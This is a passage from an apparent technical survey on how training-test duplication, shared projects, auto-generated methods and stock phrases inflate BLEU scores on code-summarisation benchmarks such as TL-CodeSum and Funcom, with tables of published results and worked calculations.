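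The model predicted 55.1% of tokens correctly when the training and test sets shared copies, and 49.1% when they did not. For identifiers alone, its accuracy was 17.7% with the copies and 8.6% without them. These are averages over five random splits, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

Allamanis then made the same comparison with other researchers' models. JsNice suggests variable names for obfuscated JavaScript, in which a tool has replaced the original names with meaningless ones. Code2vec predicts a method's name from its body. PHOG completes code by predicting the next node of its syntax tree. For docstrings, he scored output that Miceli Barone and Sennrich had given him. The last column of the table shows the scores of models he retrained without any copies.

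| Model and measure | With cross-set copies | Without | Relative change | Retrained without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, all tokens (%) | 55.1 | 49.1 | −10.9% | 49.2 |
| Small language model, identifiers (%) | 17.7 | 8.6 | −51.4% | 8.3 |
| JsNice, variable names (%) | 55.04 | 34.44 | −37.4% | 29.41 |
| Code2vec, method names (F1) | 50.98 | 44.71 | −12.3% | 46.04 |
| PHOG, node types (%) | 75.69 | 71.80 | −5.1% | 72.95 |
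| PHOG, node values (%) | 77.75 | 71.19 | −8.4% | 71.35 |
| PHOG, identifiers (%) | 61.43 | 48.94 | −20.3% | 49.05 |
| PHOG, string literals (%) | 43.89 | 25.62 | −41.6% | 24.51 |
| Docstring prediction (BLEU) | 13.86 | 12.32 | −11.1% | not tested |

The first two columns of scores give the clearer comparison, because the last column reflects changes to both what the model has learned and what the test contains. In most rows, the last column is close to the column for the unchanged model. JsNice is the main exception, and Allamanis suspects that the smaller training set hurt its performance.

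Papers often quote Allamanis's statement that copies can inflate scores "by up to 100%". The figure matches the small language model's identifier accuracy, which is 106% higher with copies than without. In his introduction, he describes the same change in reverse, as performance up to 50% worse than reported. The other measures in the table are inflated by 5% to 71%.

The share of copied files does not reliably predict how much they raise a score. JavaScript-150k and Java-Large have almost the same share, yet JsNice lost 37% on the first and code2vec lost 12% on the second. Some of this difference is due to the models and tasks, but copied files can also contain more or fewer of the items that a test counts than other files do. Copies raised JsNice's accuracy from 34.44% to 55.04%. Even if JsNice named every variable in the copied files correctly, those files must have contained at least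 31% of the tested variables to have this effect, yet only about 24% of the test files should have had a copy in the training set.

In a C# dataset that Allamanis considered for another task, choosing the right variable for a given place in the code, the duplication factor for files was 10.6%, but only 0.5% of the test items were duplicates. Most of the copied files were semi-automatically generated and had hardly any places to test. He left the task out.

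### Rare names and larger models

Copies help most with tokens that a model would otherwise rarely predict. Brackets and keywords follow from the grammar of the language, so a copy of the file adds little. A variable name or an error message may occur in only one project, which gives the model few chances to learn it. A copy of the file in the training set provides that name or message in the same place. PHOG's results fit this explanation, since its relative loss was smallest for node types and largest for string literals (the text inside quotation marks).

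The effect of copies also depends on the size of the model. Allamanis varied the length of the vectors that represent tokens in his language model, a common way to change how much a network can store. The gap between the accuracies with and without copies widened as the vectors got longer. He concluded that the model was using the extra capacity to memorise copied code. A comparison on a test set with copies can therefore favour a larger model even if it is no better on new code.

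Later studies also found that larger models memorise more, although they measured how much training text a model can reproduce, not its benchmark score. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), memorisation rose roughly with the logarithm of both the number of copies and the size of the model, across models of 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), rarer sequences that a model cannot reconstruct from a simple pattern made up 4.49% of the examples that a model with 70 million parameters had memorised, and 11.34% for one with 12 billion.

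If code benchmarks behave the same way, a single copy in the training set should help a large model more than a small one. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), it is uncertain whether duplication affects code and prose differently.

### Removing the copies from TL-CodeSum

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested five code summarisation models on TL-CodeSum's full test set and on the version without exact duplicates, leaving the training set unchanged. The models were Deepcom, CodeNN, Astattgru, NCS and Rencos. NCS is an early summarisation model based on the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Rencos looks up similar methods in the training set and uses them to write the summary.

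| Model | BLEU-FC, all samples | BLEU-FC, copies removed | BLEU-CN, all samples | BLEU-CN, copies removed | BLEU-CN on the removed samples (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rencos | 41.01 | 22.98 | 46.75 | 29.81 | 95 |
| NCS | 36.89 | 18.37 | 45.19 | 27.99 | 94 |
| Astattgru | 27.11 | 7.50 | 31.98 | 13.35 | 85 |
| CodeNN | 26.04 | 8.90 | 33.07 | 15.64 | 83 |
| Deepcom | 12.14 | 4.03 | 21.18 | 11.26 | 49 |

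On corpus-level BLEU-FC, NCS lost half its score and CodeNN two thirds. On Google's scale, NCS fell from "understandable to good translations" to "hard to get the gist", and three models ended up in the lowest category, "almost useless". The losses on sentence-level BLEU-CN were smaller, at 36 to 58%. One likely reason is that BLEU-FC has no smoothing, so it depends heavily on matches of four consecutive words, which a model seldom produces unless the comment was in its training data.

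Removing the copies also reversed the order of two models on BLEU-FC, putting CodeNN ahead of Astattgru.

Shi, Wang and colleagues do not report scores for the 2,265 removed samples, but on BLEU-CN these follow from the two scores that they do report. The average multiplied by the number of samples gives the sum of all the individual scores. For NCS:

```
all samples:        8,714 × 45.19 = 393,786
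remaining samples:  6,449 × 27.99 = 180,508
removed samples:    (393,786 − 180,508) / 2,265 = 94.2
```

A summary identical to its reference scores 100 on BLEU-CN, so NCS must have repeated most of the comments almost word for word. It averaged 28 on the remaining samples. The calculation assumes that the same trained models produced both scores. If Shi, Wang and colleagues retrained them for the second test, random variation would shift the results somewhat.

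Deepcom averaged only about 49 on the removed samples, possibly because it often failed to recognise methods it had seen in training. Each token in its flattened syntax trees combines a node's type with its value, so most of its tokens are rare. On subsets of Funcom and CodeSearchNet, 86 to 92% of the tokens were missing from its vocabulary.

The subtraction works only for sentence-level BLEU, because corpus-level BLEU is not an average over summaries. The first section gave two summaries of `tokenUrl`, one exact and one poor. Their smoothed sentence-level scores average 65.1 and the poor one scores 30.2, so doubling the average and subtracting 30.2 correctly gives 100 for the exact one. At the corpus level, the two together scored 41.3 and the poor one alone scores 0, so the same subtraction would give the exact summary 82.6 instead of 100.

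A program that only memorised the training set could outscore Deepcom on the full test set. It would output the stored comment for any method that was in the training set, and nothing for new methods. If it scored 95 on the removed copies, as Rencos did, it would score about 25 on the full test set, compared with Deepcom's 21.18.

The scores after removal may still be too high, because Shi, Wang and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and near-duplicates can remain. TL-CodeSum is also split by method rather than by project, so many test samples come from the same projects as training samples.

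### A second test on the same Java data

*GypSum* (2022), a paper about another summarisation model, repeats the test on the same Java dataset and adds a Python dataset of 87,226 samples. It reports that 39% of the Java test samples and 21% of the Python ones are identical to a training sample. The Java figure is well above the 26% that Shi, Wang and colleagues removed. The two teams may have compared the code in different forms. For example, methods that differ only in their numbers and strings become identical when those are replaced with placeholders.

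The paper takes many of its scores for the full test sets from earlier publications, which may have calculated BLEU differently. The following four models are the ones that the GypSum team trained itself:

| Model | Java, all samples | Java, copies removed | Python, all samples | Python, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GypSum | 48.57 | 21.35 | 35.88 | 25.22 |
| CodeBERT | 46.64 | 19.47 | 34.34 | 24.12 |
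| CodeT5 | 46.01 | 19.42 | 34.31 | 24.07 |
| Rencos | 44.77 | 18.69 | 29.20 | 21.55 |

CodeBERT and CodeT5 were pretrained on large amounts of code before the team trained them on the benchmark, but their scores still fell by about 58% on Java and 30% on Python. The scores are averages over summaries, so the same subtraction gives 86 to 91 for the removed Java samples and 58 to 76 for the removed Python samples.

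The order of the four models did not change, and GypSum's lead over CodeBERT on Java stayed at about 1.9 points. So copies can more than double every score in a table without changing which model ranks first.

### Are copied methods simply easier?

Removing copied samples from a test set may also make it harder. Programmers may tend to copy conventional methods whose comments are easy to predict, and a model would do better on those than on the rest even if it had never seen them. Some of the fall in BLEU would then occur because the remaining samples are harder, not because the model had memorized the copies.

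*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research with language models, kept the test set fixed and changed the training data. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained a CodeT5+ model on clean data to detect vulnerable functions, then trained five more with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the test set added. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose almost linearly with the share added. Adding 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

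The second formula predicts a straight line if the difference in score between seen and new samples stays constant as s grows. An increase of 0.08 to 0.11 at s = 0.2 would correspond to a difference of 0.4 to 0.55. This estimate is rough because F1 is not a simple average over samples.

The experiment shows that seeing test samples in training is enough to raise a score considerably, regardless of their difficulty. It does not show how much of the drop in score on TL-CodeSum came from memorization, because it used a different task and model. Still, NCS averaged 94 on the removed samples. Even simple methods can be described in many ways, so a model could hardly match the programmers' wording that closely without having seen it.

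### Adding copies to a clean test set

Shi, Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding randomly chosen training samples to the deduplicated TL-CodeSum test set to produce test sets with different shares of copies. The models' training data stayed the same. Because the added samples were random, they should have been no easier than the rest of the training set. All five models scored higher as the share of copies increased.

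Rencos scored markedly higher when the training and test sets shared copies. Shi, Wang and colleagues suspect that its search finds the test method itself in the training set, together with the correct comment. Other models have to store the comment in their parameters during training, but Rencos can read it during the test. A retrieval-based model like Rencos can therefore gain from a copy it would never have memorised.

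The same problem can arise with large language models. *CoRaCMG* (2025) describes a system that helps such models write commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. The system searches a collection for the most similar earlier change and adds that change and its message to the model's prompt. The collection overlapped with the source of the test data, so the example could be identical to the test item. If it was, the prompt contained the answer, whether or not the item was in the model's training data.

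The ranking of the models also changed with the share of copies. CodeNN beat Astattgru on the clean test set but was no better than Astattgru on any of the test sets with copies. This can happen because, under the second formula, each model's score rises roughly in a straight line from its score on new samples towards its score on seen ones as the share of copies grows. If one model is better on new samples and another on seen ones, their lines cross at some share of copies.

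Random training samples added to a test set only approximate the copies that occur naturally. On the original TL-CodeSum test set, where about a quarter of the samples are copies, CodeNN still leads Astattgru by 28.24 to 25.90 on the corrected BLEU-DC. An added sample always has exactly the comment that the model saw in training, while a natural copy may have a different one. A natural copy may also appear several times in the training set, which gives a model more chances to learn it.

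### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated Allamanis's experiments or those on TL-CodeSum with models from 2025 or 2026. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (November 2026), a study of repetition in code used for training, still cites Allamanis for the finding that copies inflate scores. The size of the effect in current models is therefore unknown.

The closest recent experiment concerns copies in pre-training data, the large collections that models learn from before they are trained for a particular task. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, inserted test samples with their correct answers into the pre-training data of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. After full training on the benchmark, neither model scored significantly higher than a version pre-trained without the insertions. Without that further training, GPT-2 did score higher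 with the insertions.

Yang and colleagues also tested two larger models from 2023, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion. On summarisation, the models scored 6.5 to 18.4% higher on samples from their pre-training data than on versions of those samples with changed names.

These increases are much smaller than those on TL-CodeSum, but the training differs. Training on a benchmark repeats each sample many times, shortly before the test and in the same format, whereas in pre-training the sample is one among millions. If a current model were trained on TL-CodeSum's training set, the shared copies would probably still raise its score a lot.

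However, people test most current models by giving them the test question in a prompt, without first training them on the benchmark's own training set. Copies in that set then have no effect unless the prompt includes examples from it.

*To See is Not to Master* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to use private code libraries through automatically written exercises, and reports that the improvement did not depend heavily on exercises that resembled the test. The researchers removed exercises that used exactly the same set of library functions as a test problem, and those in the top 5% by similarity, then retrained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Because a smaller training set can lower a score by itself, they compared these models with models that had lost the same number of exercises at random.

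This is consistent with the results for copies. The exercises resembled the test problems but were not copied from the test, so removing the exercises is not the same as removing exact duplicates. It suggests that similarity between training and test data does not always harm a benchmark.

### Whether copies belong in a test set

Real code is full of copies, so a test set without them may be less realistic. For example, JsNice's developers told Allamanis that people often submit code bundled with parts of other projects and well-known libraries, in many different versions. Recognising a known library and restoring its original names is useful to these people, so Allamanis agreed that JsNice should be trained and tested on copies for this purpose.

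*Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) makes a similar case for decompiled code, which a program reconstructs from finished software. Such software often includes common libraries like the database SQLite, and the reconstructed code is hard to read, so a summary helps even if the function is known. The study treats copies as part of the task and reports scores with and without them. Without copies, BLEU fell from 60.83 to 45.86 for functions written in C and from 58.82 to 42.48 for decompiled functions.

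These drops in score can't be compared directly with those on TL-CodeSum, because the researchers also removed copies from the training set and retrained the models. The dataset shrank from 214,587 functions to 79,673. The smaller training set probably explains little of the drop, since training on half or a quarter of the original data hardly affected the score.

Some near-copies also survived the cleaning. The researchers examined 25 high-scoring summaries from the deduplicated version. In every case, the training set contained a function with a similar summary, and the names tended to be similar too. The duplicate detector, which was based on Allamanis's, missed these functions because their bodies were different enough.

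Allamanis argues that a model's intended use should decide whether its test set contains copies. The test set should resemble the code on which people will use the model. For code completion, it should exclude copies, because programmers paste a copied passage all at once and do not need suggestions for each token. Copies do belong in a test of restoring names in bundled libraries. The same model can need both tests. JsNice's accuracy on new code is 34.44%, for example, but someone who submits mostly known libraries could expect higher accuracy.

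Summarisation is less clear-cut. A tool that suggests comments while programmers write new methods will mostly process new code, while one that documents a large existing codebase will also process copies. However, exact copies with a known comment would not need a language model, because comparing hashes, as in the previous section, would find the comment with less computation and without errors in wording.

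A benchmark may contain the wrong share of copies even if some copies belong in the test. In TL-CodeSum, that share resulted from the choice of projects, the lack of a duplicate filter and the random split. Nobody estimated how often a user would ask about a copied method. Shi, Wang and colleagues recommend a test set without duplicates to measure how well a model handles new code, and additional tests with different shares of copies to reflect realistic use.

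Separate scores for new and copied samples make it possible to estimate a model's score on any mix of the two. On BLEU-CN, NCS scores 28 on TL-CodeSum test samples with no exact copy in the training set and about 94 on the copies. It would average about 31 on a codebase where 5% of the methods were copies and the rest resembled the dataset. On the published test set, where 26% of the samples are copies, it averages 45.

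## Scores gained from same-project, auto-generated and empty methods

A test sample can be easy even if the training set contains no copy of it. Methods in one project share names and phrases, so a model trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest. Getters, test stubs and other routine methods often have comments that follow from their names. The name and parameters are all a model has to work from when a method is empty, but they are sometimes enough. The effect of shared projects is the best documented of these. Splitting a dataset by method instead of by project raised BLEU by a third in one experiment and nearly quadrupled it in another. The evidence on auto-generated methods is weak, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of empty ones.

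### What methods in one project have in common

Java programmers often write several methods that have the same name but take different parameters, which is called overloading. The `countMatches` method from the earlier sections counts how often a word occurs in a text. The same project might contain a version for single letters:

```java
public static int countMatches(String text, char letter) {
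    int count = 0;
    for (char c : text.toCharArray()) {
        if (c == letter) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

Suppose its comment is "counts how often a letter occurs in a text". The two methods share only 5 of their 13 distinct identifiers and literals, a similarity of 0.38, so a duplicate detector with a threshold of 0.8 would not flag them as duplicates. But a model that has memorised the first comment can repeat it for the second method and get eight of nine words right. The repeated comment would have a BLEU score of 59.7, even without smoothing. Google's scale rates a translation with that score as "very high quality", although the comment is wrong about what the method counts.

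Methods with different names can share vocabulary. *Project-Level Encoding for Neural Source Code Summarization of Subroutines* (2021) gives the example of a method `book()` in the class `Seat` of a project called AircraftTravel, with the summary "book seat on airplane". The method's name provides the verb, but "seat" and "airplane" must come from the surrounding code. The researchers gave a model information about the rest of the project, which improved its summaries but hardly improved its choice of verb. A model trained on other AircraftTravel methods has probably already seen those nouns.

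Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, measured how similar the comments on different methods are. They drew random pairs of methods from the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub, treated one comment in each pair as a model's output and scored it against the other. The average BLEU score was about 3 for methods from different projects, a few points higher for methods from the same project, and about 22 for methods from the same class. They had removed getters, setters and all but one of each group of overloaded methods, and found that leaving them in changed the scores by one to three points.

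An average of 22 was close to the best published results on some datasets at the time. On such a dataset, a program that copied the comment from a random other method in the same class might have matched the best models. Gros and colleagues also scored 40 pairs of methods that do the same job in two competing libraries, which averaged about 32. The comments in these pairs were much shorter, so the comparison is rough.

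### Splitting by method or by project

LeClair and McMillan tested the effect of splitting Funcom by project or by method. They split the dataset at random four times each way and trained the same small neural network on each of the eight versions.

| Split | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By project | 17.81 | 16.73 | 17.11 | 17.99 | 17.41 |
| By method | 20.97 | 23.74 | 23.67 | 23.68 | 23.02 |

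The lowest score with data split by method is three points above the highest score with data split by project, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. LeClair and McMillan call the increase a false boost because they consider it unrealistic to train on methods from the projects in the test set.

Shi, Wang and colleagues found larger differences. They trained their five summarisation models on Funcom and on the Java part of CodeSearchNet, and for CodeSearchNet they added a split by class, which keeps the methods of a class together but can separate the classes of a project. The scores are on the corrected BLEU-DC:

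| Model | CodeSearchNet, by project | by class | by method | Funcom, by project | by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCS | 6.66 | 17.96 | 25.17 | 18.07 | 29.03 |
| Rencos | 6.65 | 14.37 | 19.56 | 15.47 | 23.81 |
| Astattgru | 6.86 | 11.72 | 15.83 | 15.58 | 21.73 |
| CodeNN | 3.32 | 9.57 | 12.71 | 12.64 | 18.68 |
| Deepcom | 1.98 | 6.14 | 7.85 | 9.12 | 11.65 |

Copies probably explain little of the gap on CodeSearchNet, because its makers had removed exact duplicates and near-duplicates. Shi, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to similar tokens and code patterns within a project. In support of this, the share of CodeSearchNet tokens missing from the models' vocabulary fell from 48.7% with the split by project to 34.0% with the split by method.

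For NCS, splitting by class instead of by project added 11.3 points, and splitting by method instead of by class added another 7.2. Most of the gain therefore came from other classes in the same project. A trained model can draw on whichever training samples most resemble the test method, and a large project offers many candidates. The gain is thus compatible with the finding that two random comments from one project are hardly more alike than two from different projects.

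In both experiments, changing the split also changed which methods were in the test set, and test sets can differ a lot in difficulty. Gros and colleagues ran a simple search program on a Java dataset that came divided by project into ten folds, each with a different test set. The program's BLEU score ranged from 20.6 to 48.4 across the folds, so a single split by project doesn't give a precise score.

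Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, removed this uncertainty by testing on the same methods each time. They collected code from 160 large Java projects and built training sets of 50,879 samples each. One set included other methods from the test projects, and another did not. They also removed test samples that exactly duplicated a training sample. On 3,362 shared test methods, the Transformer model that Shi, Wang and colleagues call NCS scored 58.1 BLEU when trained on the first set and 14.1 when trained on the second. It reproduced the programmer's comment word for word 41.1% of the time with the first set and 1.7% with the second.

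Repeated comments seem to be much of the reason. Across their shared test sets, 56.3% of the samples had a comment that also occurred in the training data, but only 16.5% had code that did. Removing the samples with identical code hardly changed the scores, but removing those with identical comments lowered them. Even then, models that had trained on the test projects still did better. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models were better at following training samples than at writing new summaries.

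### Whether the ranking of models changes

Shi, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of their five models stayed "basically unchanged" between splits. They conclude that one kind of split is enough to compare models if time or data is short. In their results, CodeNN and Deepcom are the bottom two in every column, and NCS comes first in every column except CodeSearchNet by project, where Astattgru leads by 0.2 points. Astattgru's score there varied widely between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.07. In another experiment on the same split, it scored 5.01, which would put it third.

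The gaps between models did change, though. On CodeSearchNet, NCS leads Rencos by 0.01 points when the data is split by project and by 5.61 points when it is split by method. The two models are therefore practically equal on unfamiliar projects, but the split by method alone would suggest that NCS is clearly better.

Training on other methods from the test projects can also change which model ranks higher. Nie and colleagues compared code2vec, which predicts method names, with a related model, code2seq. With those methods in the training set, code2vec had an F1 score of 57.9 and code2seq 46.5. Without them, code2vec scored 16.7 and code2seq 33.0. Code2seq assembles a name from parts, whereas code2vec picks a complete name from those in its training set. Code2vec therefore works well if the project reuses its names, but it can't produce a new one.

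The advice to use a single split is therefore safe only for models that benefit about equally from familiar projects. A comparison between a model that reuses answers from its training data and one that generates new ones should also include tests on unfamiliar projects.

### Tools that work inside a known project

A split by project is the right test for a tool that will document unfamiliar code, but many tools work inside a project that already has comments. LeClair and McMillan make an exception for comment generators built into a programmer's editor, which can use the project's existing code. The training set should then contain only code older than the test code. If a programmer asks for a comment at revision 75 in a project that eventually reaches revision 100, the model may learn from revisions 1 to 74, but not from revisions 76 to 100, which would not have existed yet.

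Nie and colleagues tested this case by training on code from before 2019 and testing on methods added during 2020. On 2,220 shared test methods, the Transformer scored 56.1 when its training data included older code from the same projects, and 14.3 when it was trained only on other projects. A split by project would therefore greatly underestimate how well such a tool works.

A random split by method overestimates a model's performance, because the training set then includes code written after the test methods. On another 2,013 shared test methods, the Transformer scored 65.6 when trained with the random split and 56.3 when trained only on older code. Nie and colleagues would keep the random split only for the case where a programmer has commented part of a project and wants to document the rest in one go.

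Examples from the same project also helped larger models when included in the prompt. Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization*, gave OpenAI's Codex ten methods with their comments before each test method. Across eight Java and Python projects, the average BLEU score was 21.74 with examples from other projects and 24.37 with older examples from the same project. The score rose in every project, but much of the average gain came from one Android library, which rose from 26.97 to 39.46. The other seven projects gained an average of 1.2 points.

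*Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Arakelyan et al., 2023) reports a much larger effect for Codex on JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet. Its score rose from 6.84 with eight random examples to 19.00 with eight from the same project. Each project's functions were divided at random, so some examples may have been newer than the test function. The ChatGPT model of the time improved only from 6.58 to 9.15. The paper explains that this model often refused to answer when the input was vague, and these refusals scored 0.

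They also point out that CodeSearchNet's split by project can put one of an organisation's projects in the training set and another in the test set. Codex scored 20.72 when given examples from the same organisation as the test function. Some of those examples may have come from the same project as the function, so the result does not show how much an organisation's other projects help.

These models are several years old, and it is unclear how large the effect is in current ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) examines how changes in author, date, vocabulary, syntax and programming language affect code models, but does not treat a change of project as a separate case.

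### Names that give the comment away

A program could produce Funcom's comment "test the constructor" by splitting the name `testConstructor` at the capital letter and inserting "the", without reading the method's body. The same rule turns `createTextPane` into "create the text pane", which is also the exact comment in Funcom. Shi, Mu and colleagues cite these as examples of comments that add almost nothing to the method's name. A model can get them right by splitting the name, which is much easier than summarising code.

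The benefit to the score depends on the BLEU variant. With add-one smoothing, "test the constructor" scores 100 if it matches the reference exactly. Without smoothing, the same summary scores 0 when scored alone, because three words contain no four-word sequence. In corpus-level BLEU, it adds matches to the one-, two- and three-word precisions but not to the four-word precision.

Getters and setters are similarly predictable. *Mercem* (2019), a paper on suggesting method names, describes them as the category with the richest hints, because most have a standard body and ordinary development tools can generate them. In that task, the model predicts the name from the body, but the link between name and body also helps with summaries. If the method `getWidth` returns the field `width`, "returns the width" is a good guess at the summary.

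LeClair and McMillan also tested the effect of auto-generated code. They made four new splits by project without removing the auto-generated files. The model scored an average of 18.0 (19.11, 19.09, 18.04 and 15.66), compared with 17.4 when they removed these files.

This is weak evidence of a gain. The difference is 0.6 points, but the four scores with auto-generated code span 3.5 points, and the lowest is below all four scores without it. The standard error of the difference, estimated from the spread of the eight runs, is about 0.9 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. LeClair and McMillan attribute the variation to some projects containing far more auto-generated code than others. They still recommend taking reasonable precautions to remove it. That is sensible, but these results provide little support for it.

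Getters, setters and tests in ordinary files were present in both versions, so the experiment did not test their effect. CAT flags almost 30% of the filtered dataset as auto-generated, so these methods could affect the score more. If a model averaged 10 points more on them than on the rest, they would raise its overall score by about 3 points. Shi, Mu and colleagues suspect that these methods provide an "easy gain", but did not score them separately.

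### Empty methods

For an empty method, a model receives only the signature: the name, parameters and return type. The comment on Funcom's empty method `end()` describes an automaton, which does not appear in the signature, so a model is likely to score close to 0. But the comment on `testConstructor` would be just as easy to guess if the method's body were empty. Empty methods can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how many have comments that can be guessed from their names.

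Empty methods can also distort a count of duplicates. Two empty methods with the same signature have identical code, even if one belongs to an automaton and the other to a video player and their comments are unrelated.

The previous section's formula for copies also applies to empty methods. They change a test score by their share of the test set times the difference between the average scores on them and on the rest. In Funcom, that share is about 0.016. If a model averages 20 on the other methods, getting every empty method exactly right would raise its overall score by 0.016 × 80, or 1.3 points, and scoring 0 on all of them would lower it by 0.3 points. Both extremes are unlikely. An average of 40 on the empty methods would raise the overall score by 0.3 points. The calculation assumes sentence-level BLEU and leaves out any harm that empty methods do during training.

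No published study appears to have scored a model with and without empty methods while leaving everything else unchanged. Shi, Mu and colleagues removed empty methods together with eleven other kinds of noise, so their results do not show what the empty methods alone contributed.

The limit of 1.3 points applies only to datasets with as few empty methods as Funcom. Nie and colleagues discarded 77,769 cases of methods without a body, most of them presumably abstract methods, which Java programmers declare in one class and implement in another. Their dataset had 77,475 samples after all filtering. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because they took three yearly snapshots of each project and later merged identical samples, but bodiless methods still appear to be common in unfiltered Java code. If such methods made up 20% of a test set and the model averaged 20 on the rest, they could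 raise its score by up to 16 points or lower it by up to 4.

### Stock phrases

Comments are repetitive even across unrelated projects. According to *Action Word Prediction for Neural Source Code Summarization* (2021), 71% of the comments in Funcom's training set begin with one of forty words. Many also continue in a standard way, as in "returns true if" or "creates a new".

A model can score well with these phrases alone. Suppose it writes "returns true if the list is empty" for a method whose comment is "returns true if the user is active". Five of seven words match, as do three of six two-word sequences, two of five three-word sequences and one of four four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU score of 43.5 without smoothing, although the summary has the wrong object and property.

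Gros and colleagues compared four code datasets with WMT19, a collection of German and English news texts used to train translation systems. Single-word frequencies followed a similar pattern in all of them, but three-word sequences were far more repetitive in the code comments. To measure the effect on BLEU, the team replaced up to 100 of the most frequent three-word sequences in the reference texts with random tokens and recalculated the score. It generally fell further for comments than for translations. When they replaced single words instead, the score mostly fell further for translations. A model can therefore gain more from learning a few common phrases in code summarisation than in translation.

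They also tested how far a program could get by reusing comments. For each test method, they used the standard search engine Solr to find the most similar code in the training set and output its comment unchanged. They compared the results with published scores for neural models:

| Dataset | BLEU variant | Retrieval | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, 69,708 pairs | BLEU-NCS | 45.6 | 44.6 |
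| Python docstrings, shortened | BLEU-NCS | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Funcom, first version | BLEU-FC | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Funcom, second version | BLEU-FC | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| C# from Stack Overflow | BLEU-CN | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German to English news | SacreBLEU | 2.2 | 42.7 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the BLEU variants differ. The first dataset appears to be TL-CodeSum, where exact copies make up about a quarter of the test set, which would explain why retrieval does well there. The results on Funcom are more informative, because the dataset has few exact duplicates and its split by project prevents the search engine from finding another method from the same project. The retrieved comment usually belonged to a different method in a different project, yet the average score was within two points of the best neural model's. Similar code and stock phrases must account for much of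 the retrieval score, along with any near-duplicates left in Funcom.

Retrieval did poorly on the Stack Overflow dataset, and Gros and colleagues suspect this is because the site discourages repeated questions. Retrieval failed almost completely on the news texts, which contain little repetition.

The neural models and the search engine could have reached similar average scores on Funcom by getting different samples right, so the similarity does not prove that the neural models were also reusing comments. But a neural model's score is little evidence that it understands code if a search engine scores almost as well. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend running a simple retrieval program on every new summarisation dataset.

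They also found, in 10,000 random pairs of samples from each dataset, that similar code was hardly more likely to have similar comments. Among pairs with some overlap in both code and comments, or in both languages for the translations, the rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.15 for the code datasets and 0.70 for the translations. Retrieval can still succeed on code because a search engine picks the closest match from the whole training set, which in Funcom has over 1.9 million methods, whereas two random methods rarely have much in common.

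## Why cleaning the training data can raise the score

Cleaning the training set often improves a model, because a model trained on damaged comments learns to write damaged comments. When Shi, Mu and colleagues retrained NCS on a cleaned version of PCSD, its BLEU score rose from 11.36 to 16.48. NCS lost up to half its score when copies were removed from the TL-CodeSum test set, but this does not contradict the PCSD result, because that experiment changed the test rather than the model.

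### Four combinations of training and test data

Anyone who has an original and a cleaned version of both sets can produce four scores. Those in this table are invented, although the upper row is close to NCS's actual results on TL-CodeSum:

| | Original test set | Cleaned test set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original data | 45 | 28 |
| Trained on cleaned data | 33 | 32 |

A paper that used the benchmark as published would report a score of 45. The same trained model scores 28 on the cleaned test set, so the published score is inflated by 17 points. This is the only comparison in the table that measures the inflation, because it keeps the model the same.

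Retraining on cleaned data raises the score on the cleaned test set from 28 to 32. Both models take the same test, so the 4-point gain comes from removing noise from the training data. On the original test set, retraining lowers the score from 45 to 33, because the new model has not memorised the copied answers. The retrained model is still better on new code. Its two scores, 33 and 32, are close because its training data no longer contains copies of the test samples.

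Comparing the score after cleaning both sets with the published score would show a fall from 45 to 32. Cleaning removes 17 points of inflation and adds a gain of 4, so the score falls by 13 points, which could make readers think that cleaning made the model worse.

### Retraining on cleaned data

Shi, Mu and colleagues trained three models, NCS, Rencos and NNGen, on each of the four summarisation datasets. NNGen finds the most similar training sample and outputs its comment unchanged. They prepared three versions of each training set: the original, a version filtered with their tool CAT, and, to control for size, a random subset of the original with as many pairs as the filtered version. Filtering removed 39% of the training pairs in Funcom, 29% in CodeSearchNet Java, 23% in TL-CodeSum and 9% in PCSD.

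They scored all 36 trained models on test sets filtered with CAT. The scores are BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU, which uses sequences of up to four words. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Random subset | Filtered | Gain over original (%) | Gain over random subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | NNGen | 10.05 | 8.09 | 11.20 | 11 | 38 |
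| Funcom | NCS | 6.42 | 5.31 | 7.64 | 19 | 44 |
| Funcom | Rencos | 6.43 | 6.42 | 7.44 | 16 | 16 |
| TL-CodeSum | NNGen | 20.74 | 27.51 | 35.19 | 70 | 28 |
| TL-CodeSum | NCS | 27.09 | 23.89 | 31.38 | 16 | 31 |
| TL-CodeSum | Rencos | 29.19 | 28.93 | 37.00 | 27 | 28 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | NNGen | 3.42 | 2.62 | 4.96 | 45 | 89 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | NCS | 3.02 | 2.88 | 3.87 | 28 | 34 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | Rencos | 2.64 | 2.43 | 4.56 | 73 | 88 |
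| PCSD | NNGen | 10.45 | 9.91 | 14.00 | 34 | 41 |
| PCSD | NCS | 11.36 | 10.17 | 16.48 | 45 | 62 |
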